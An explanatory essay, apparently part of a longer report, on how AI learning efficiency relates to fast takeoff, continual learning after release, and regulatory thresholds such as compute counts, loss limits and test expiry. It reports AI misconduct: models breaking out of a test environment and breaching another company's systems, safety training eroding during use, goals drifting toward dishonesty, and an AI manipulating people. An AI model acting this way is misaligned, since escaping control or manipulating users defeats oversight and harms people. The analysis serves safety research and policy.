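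Fast learning seems more necessary when the system starts with little power and its opponents are alert, and less so as people give it more authority. A system that already ran a country's electricity supply, public administration and much of its army would have far fewer people to outwit, and it would have learned most of what it needed by doing that work.

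## Would more efficient learning make AI more dangerous?

Many kinds of harm don't require a fast learner, but if a system learned as efficiently as a person, the danger might grow faster and with less warning than it does now. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has argued this. Like LeCun, he thinks language models will never match people at everything important, but he is far more worried than LeCun about what will replace them.

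### Byrnes's argument for a sudden jump

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), "foom" means that an AI system goes very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent, or much better than people at figuring things out in almost every field. Byrnes's idea of AGI is close to the efficiency definition, because he cares about whether a system can work out what it doesn't know, not how much it knows already. He imagines superintelligent systems that have never come across cryptocurrency, spend a day studying it and end up understanding it better than any expert. His argument has five steps:

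1. A much better way of learning exists, because the brain uses one. A single brain design, which fits in a fairly small genome, was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets.
2. Somebody will eventually discover a similar method for machines, probably in 5 to 25 years.
3. The method will need very little computation, perhaps a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022.
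4. Once it does anything impressive, researchers will need only 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence.
5. The jump will therefore take two years at most, and possibly less than a week.

The fourth step is the most unusual. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, has millions of person-years of research in the same gap. Byrnes's reason is that language models get their abilities by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but does little to help them go beyond what people know. A brain-like system would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did, and would look useless next to language models for a long time. By the time it could do something they couldn't, it would have nearly everything it needed to surpass people too. Developers could then make it bigger and faster, and copy it.

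The third step would give many groups access to the technology. A commenter on the post estimated that 3 × 10²³ calculations, roughly what a brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025. Byrnes puts the lifetime total at about 2 × 10²², which would cost around $13,000 at the same rate. He expects that tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system and that monitoring large data centers would help only slightly.

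But a system could need less data without needing less computation. If it learned from one lifetime's experience but needed an enormous data center to do it, it would be about as easy to notice as today's models. Byrnes expects the need for both to fall together, based on his view of how the brain works, and much of his pessimism about regulation depends on the fall in computation.

### Would a weak version come first?

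Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply under *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that developers would have a worse version of the new method before they had a good one. They would run it on huge clusters and combine it with language models, which would make progress more gradual. He expects somebody to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He also points out that a simple idea can take a long time to get right. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but building one took years of research.

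Greenblatt put the chance of a small team going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks at about 3%, assuming the team has fewer than 32 high-end AI chips and gets there before any larger group builds powerful AI. This estimate doesn't quite match Byrnes's scenario, which allows up to two years.

Byrnes doubts that mixing in imitation would help. If Alice automatically repeated whatever she heard Bob say, she would learn less than if she asked him what he meant. Greenblatt answers that language models don't just repeat things, since training on other people's code makes them better in many settings.

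Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's method may consist of 20 separate innovations, and a machine with only some of them should already be somewhat intelligent. A third commenter replied that copying a finished design is different. Steam engines also developed gradually, but a copy of a modern one may not run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that partial versions will exist, but he doesn't expect them to do anything that language models can't already do.

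The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone would notice the partial versions. There isn't much evidence either way. Greenblatt notes that chess and Go programs took years to improve from ordinary players' level to champions', which favors a slower transition. One commenter complained that parts of Byrnes's post rest only on his intuition, which seems fair for the figure of 0 to 30 person-years.

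Developments since 2025 have counted against one of Byrnes's supporting claims, that language models would remain research tools, comparable to a search engine or a programming library, and not become autonomous researchers. Claude's progress on the zeros of the zeta function, with little human guidance, is hard to reconcile with that claim. In early 2026 he told Liron, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that he should not have predicted a "plateau" for language models, and that he would probably have been surprised by how much they can do. He still expected a new kind of AI to surpass them, and put the chance of doom at 90%.

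If language models invented the efficient learner, as Forethought thinks automated researchers could, people would already take AI seriously by the time it arrived. Byrnes isn't sure this would matter, because he worries mainly about what happens after the discovery.

### Who gains when AI needs less data

More efficient learning could also change who has powerful AI without any sudden jump. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes an access effect, where people need less data to reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where people get better performance from a given amount of data.

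In an example with invented numbers, suppose that a system's error rate is 1 divided by the square root of the number of training examples, and that a new method makes each example as useful as 100 were before.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate, old method | 1% | 0.1% |
| Error rate, new method | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Average successes before an error, old method | 99 | 999 |
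| Average successes before an error, new method | 999 | 9,999 |

The small firm now performs as well as the large one used to, which is the access effect. But the large firm has gained 9,000 successes between errors, and the small firm only 900. In a task where a single mistake can do great harm, such as driving, the large firm may be the only one whose product is good enough to sell.

Tucker and colleagues add that large firms often get more value from the same improvement. If better recommendations make each user 5% more active, a company with a billion users gains more than a company with a thousand. So efficient learning could spread AI to more people and still leave the largest companies further ahead.

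More efficient learning would allow new uses of AI where data are scarce or expensive. Few texts survive in some ancient languages, and medical tests, chemical experiments and robot trials cost money. Harmful uses would also become easier. A method for making realistic fake videos of a person (deepfakes) is much more dangerous if it needs 32 frames of video than if it needs thousands of hours, because few people appear in that much video. Defenders would get better tools too, so the overall effect depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more and how quickly defenders adopt those tools.

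### Data needs as a brake and a warning

Byrnes uses the example of running a restaurant to illustrate AI's present need for data. Researchers who expect language models to run one usually imagine a project that collects emails and files from many successful owners, or builds a simulated restaurant for practice, though no human owner has ever needed either. Such a project can be slow and expensive, and sometimes the data don't exist. Greenblatt thinks this difference between human and AI learning won't matter much once AI systems can carry out these projects themselves.

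For a dangerous skill, the same delay is a safeguard. Suppose a reckless company wants to teach its system a rare specialty, and an expert needs ten hours to write each worked example. If the system needs 1,000 examples, writing them takes 10,000 hours, or a year of work for five experts. Recruiting them takes time, other people may hear about it, and any of the five might warn the authorities. If the system needs only ten examples, one expert could write them in two and a half weeks.

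This safeguard is weaker than the example suggests. Recruiters' advertisements showed Patel some of the office skills AI companies wanted, but outsiders can't see how a company trains its models in simulation. Needing a lot of data also doesn't limit skills that models already have, such as finding security flaws. More efficient learning would remove the safeguard only for skills where examples are still scarce.

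Some developers try to create that scarcity by removing dangerous material from the training data. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) warns that this may stop working if a system can learn the missing material after release. A malicious user could supply it in small pieces that each look harmless, and the system could remember them all.

### Systems that outgrow their tests

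Learning after release causes a broader problem. Byrnes points out that a system may fail a test for a dangerous ability and acquire that ability later. Developers now run most of their safety tests on a finished model before releasing it. Many techniques for aligning models also assume that the model doesn't change, according to *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk.

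Several groups want to change that. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a record of an investor meeting in which the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, apparently made continual learning central to its research. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the record is genuine.

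Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that long conversations can already weaken a model's refusals, even though its weights stay fixed. Ordinary work might also make a system more dangerous. For example, a coding assistant that helps a security researcher every day might become skilled at breaking into computers. Each customer's copy would have a different history, so retesting every copy after every change would be impractical. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest putting systems through many simulated histories before release, then trying to predict how each copy will change.

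Learning efficiency affects how soon a test result goes out of date. A system that needs 100,000 examples to learn a new skill might stay close to the tested version for months, while one that needs ten could gain skills the tested version lacked in an afternoon. Efficiency matters most when copies learn separately, because even a slow learner with a million users could gather 100,000 examples in a day if its copies shared what they learned.

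If a system keeps learning after release, its goals might change along with its skills. Developers can choose training exercises that don't reward bad behavior, but after release the system learns from its actual work, which might reward it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this change to the way people who bill by the hour gradually become less honest about how they spend their time. If copies share a memory, one copy's bad habits could spread to the others. The risk is much greater if the changes are unlimited and hidden in the weights than if they are limited and stored as text that people can read and delete.

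The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that learning could accidentally erase safety training. The weights that make a model refuse harmful requests overlap with those that hold its skills, so catastrophic forgetting could affect both.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the gains from safety training remained after further training for helpfulness. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents were least safe at the start of a session and became much safer after 5 to 10 ordinary tasks. Both results are reassuring about moderate amounts of harmless experience, but they don't cover months of work under commercial pressure or users who are trying to corrupt the system.

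There is also evidence that tests before release can miss problems that appear over a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company's staff used for long tasks. It failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests and restored limited use. The failures came from the model's persistence and not necessarily from anything it had learned, but a system that also learned during long tasks would be even harder to test in advance. Few companies publicly discuss how a model might change during use. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found that only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos explicitly considered misalignment spreading while a model is in use.

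### Could continual learning raise the alarm first?

Early forms of continual learning might alert people to AI's dangers before adding much to them. The first continual learners might only adapt to one workplace, with the broad but shallow competence that pretraining provides, not the depth that reinforcement learning adds. That could be enough to replace many workers and get politicians' attention, but the systems couldn't give themselves the deep new skills that a takeover might require.

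This seems plausible for a few years, but it depends on the first versions being weak. A commenter on Byrnes's post hoped for something similar from brain-like systems, which might "learn badly before they learn well" and so give people time to see the danger. But better memory could also let agents carry out much longer projects, including harmful ones. Voters who lose their jobs may demand job protections, which wouldn't necessarily reduce catastrophic risk.

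### Teaching a system what people want

Efficient learning could also make AI safer. Careful human judgment is one of the most expensive kinds of training data, and Tucker and colleagues expect methods that rely on human oversight to become more practical as systems need less of that data. A developer whose model needs 100,000 judgments about acceptable behavior will have to use hurried raters or other AI systems, but if the model needs only 500, a panel of experts could spend an hour discussing each one. The developer could also correct a newly discovered fault with a few examples, before the system had done much harm.

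A system that generalizes better might also apply what it has learned properly in situations that nobody thought to include in its training data. But Tucker and colleagues warn that if a small training set is enough for a high score, developers may be tempted to release a system without ever having seen it handle rare cases. A large training set tends to include some of these cases, which help developers find out where the system fails.

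A model that learns quickly from good examples also learns quickly from bad ones. Narrow training already has unintended effects. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, when a developer rewarded a model for having a "Nerdy" personality, the model began to mention goblins more often. In other experiments, training a model on one kind of bad behavior made it behave badly in unrelated situations. A more efficient learner might need fewer examples to develop unintended behavior like this, unless it was also better at recognizing what its developers meant it to learn.

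Byrnes's deeper worry is that an AI could understand what people want without wanting it too. An efficient learner might understand human values perfectly after a few conversations and use that knowledge only to manipulate people. He thinks language models behave as well as they do partly because they learn by imitating humans, and that a brain-like system would not learn decent behavior that way. Its developers would have to design rewards that made it care about people. This should be possible, since human brains learn from rewards and can come to care about others, but Byrnes is still trying to work out how they do it.

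## What should safety rules measure?

Safety test results can go out of date when an AI learns quickly, so rules on dangerous AI have to specify what to measure and how long to trust the result. Current rules hardly use the concept of AGI. They identify models by the amount of computation used in training, lists of dangerous capabilities, or both.

### What the rules count now

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities" (European Parliament briefing, *AI Act*, 2025, last updated October 2026). The strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because nobody can test a model before it exists, the text adopted in 2024 also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer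 can argue that its model is an exception.

Developers of these models must address the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, as well as threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

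The Act doesn't mention AGI, but an annex lists evidence for the Commission to consider when it classifies a model, and one item is close to learning efficiency. That item is the model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". The Act doesn't specify how to measure it.

California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for reinforcement learning. It defines catastrophic risk by specific events, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. It treats which companies to cover as an open question. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law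 didn't apply to the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment.

In their own safety frameworks, AI developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The 2025 versions of three leading frameworks did this as follows.

| Framework | Dangerous capabilities | Highest threshold for automated AI research |
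| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | About two years of past progress in one year |
| Google DeepMind | The same weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research, undermining human control | Full automation of AI research at a competitive cost |

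None of the three used AGI or learning efficiency as a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic did set limits on the pace of AI progress, but based them on how much a system speeds up research, regardless of how it learned to do so.

### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

Regulators like to count calculations because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, and because large data centers are hard to hide. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so training a model with 1 trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ calculations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a developer would need to run about 32,000 chips for three months to reach California's line.

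But the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that recent gains have come mainly from better algorithms. He also says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would fall below California's threshold, though their developer would still have general duties under the law if it had trained even one larger model. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, cautions that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models being above the threshold.

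Suppose better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability fivefold each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need 2 × 10²⁵ next year and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below the European line too. By then, about 1,300 chips could train it in three months. Conversely, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took nearly 4 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, so it is still above the European line even though many smaller models now outperform it.

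Lowering the threshold every year by a fixed factor wouldn't quite work either. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design saves 10% of the computation in a training run of 10²⁰ calculations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A regulator who measured the savings on small models would set the threshold for large ones much too high.

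Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a compute threshold remains an easy way to find companies worth examining, but falling below the threshold is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Fewer calculations or less experience?

Kaplan's figures are about computing efficiency, so they are not evidence that Claude models learned from less data. The table shows how computing efficiency and data efficiency can differ, using three invented models that end up equally skilled.

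| | Weights used per token | Different tokens | Times through the data | Calculations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 1 | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Cheaper network | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 1 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Better learner | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 10 | 6 × 10²⁵ |

The network that used fewer calculations falls below the European threshold, although it needed as much experience as the original. The better learner needed only a tenth of the experience, but counting calculations doesn't distinguish it from the original.

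### Limiting prediction error

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining. The usual measure, called loss or log-perplexity, is:

**loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n**

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better.

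Loss falls when methods improve, so it reflects progress that a compute threshold misses. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. A drop of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate and takes less than eight months at the new one.

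But companies' figures aren't comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with logarithms that add up to −900 for both, the one that reads it as 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90, while the one that reads it as 1,300 tokens has a loss of 0.69 and would appear to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would fix this particular problem.

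Cheating is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and it satisfies any limit on how low loss can go. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones probably exist.

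Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, repeats his example of three Claude Sonnet models that had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which shows that it can miss a lot of improvement.

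Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than none. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and that capabilities would then jump if someone broke or relaxed the limit.

### Why AGI makes a poor trigger

A rule could instead apply once a system becomes AGI, but someone would have to choose the definition. Aguilera Briones sorts definitions into five families by the criterion they use: performance on tasks, replacement of paid labor, position on a scale of capabilities, similarity to a human ability profile, and efficiency in acquiring skills. A sixth position holds that no single definition is possible or desirable.

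He rated one example from each of the five families on how well it could settle a public dispute about whether a system is AGI. The efficiency definition and the human-profile definition did best. Both specify a test and whom to compare the system with, and both require breadth. OpenAI's charter got the middle rating on every criterion. Existing systems clearly counted as AGI only under the simple performance definition, which got the lowest rating on four of the five criteria, partly because the person making the claim can choose the tasks.

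Nobody has tested whether other raters would agree with him, and his evidence on the efficiency definition predates GPT-6 Astra. But his point about purpose doesn't depend on the ratings. A definition that triggers precautions can reasonably accept many false positives, which a definition for settling disputes should avoid.

Suppose that failing to review a dangerous model costs M, reviewing a harmless one costs R, and the model is dangerous with probability p. A review is worthwhile when:

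**p > R / (R + M)**

If missing a danger does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary review, the regulator should review any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. A regulator that waited until experts agreed the model was AGI would act far too late.

Whoever sets the definition gains power over everyone who has to use it. Aguilera Briones observes that the 19 countries in a Latin American AI index produce 6.6% of world output but receive only 1.12% of global AI investment, and they mostly adopt standards that foreign companies and governments wrote. He thinks such countries should at least develop the expertise to challenge those standards, and acknowledges that his own research program would benefit if they did. A threshold for a specific danger doesn't remove this imbalance of power, but it lets a government act without deciding what general intelligence is, and even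 Microsoft and OpenAI dropped AGI as a trigger in their contract.

### Putting an expiry date on a test

Learning efficiency could help with a different decision, which is when to test again. Suppose two models each pass 40% of a set of harmless exercises that resemble a dangerous task, after seeing 100 examples. The regulator's limit is 80%, so a model reaches it when its failure rate falls from 60% to 20%. Suppose also that failures fall with the number of examples, n, like this:

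**failure rate = constant / nᵇ**

A larger b means faster learning. To cut failures to a third, a model needs 3^(1/b) times as many examples, or 9 times as many if b is 0.5 and 243 times if b is 0.2.

| | Fast learner (b = 0.5) | Slow learner (b = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score today | 40% | 40% |
| Examples needed to reach 80% | 900 | 24,300 |
| Time to the limit, at 100 new examples a day | 8 days | 242 days |
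| Time to the limit, at 10,000 new examples a day | 2 hours | 2.4 days |

An ordinary performance test would give both models the same result. An inspector who repeated it after 25, 50 and 100 examples could estimate b and use it to schedule the next test. The inspector would also need to know how quickly the developer could supply new examples, because a slow learner with plenty of data can reach the limit before a fast learner with little data. The same calculation applies whether the developer retrains the model or the model learns after release.

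Real learning curves can bend suddenly, so the expiry dates would need a wide safety margin. A result can also become outdated without any learning. For example, better memory software raised Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games from 62.7% to 99.9%, and similar changes might make an agent better at hacking.

Low learning efficiency shouldn't exempt a model from testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached another company's systems. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning efficiency. A rule that exempted inefficient learners could have missed models that were already skilled at hacking.

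Tests of learning become too easy, just as performance tests do. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, an exam for language models, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025, which is close to the highest possible score because some of the questions contain errors. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning, came similarly close to the maximum in only six months. ARC Prize found that Astra, using OpenAI's memory software, scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including "none", which leaves little room to measure a better learner.

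### Limiting the pace of progress

Some US lawmakers want to regulate the speed of AI progress directly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Kinniment and colleagues found that METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that trend continued, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

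Such a limit needs a unit. METR's horizon grows faster every month when measured in hours, but steadily when measured in doublings. A forum comment, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that every common scale has this kind of problem. On an index like IQ, equal numbers of points needn't represent equal gains in ability.

Regulators could avoid choosing a scale by limiting the resources that go into AI progress. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a cap on the computation that companies spend on improving capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies relabel their research to escape the cap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their computing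 power, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents.

Measuring learning efficiency could give earlier warning than measuring growth. Suppose a developer discovers a method that raises b from 0.2 to 0.5. Its models' scores and its computing budget are the same that day, so neither a growth limit nor a spending cap would detect the discovery. Testing how quickly a model trained with the new method learns could reveal the improvement before the capabilities appeared, provided the developer let inspectors test unreleased models.
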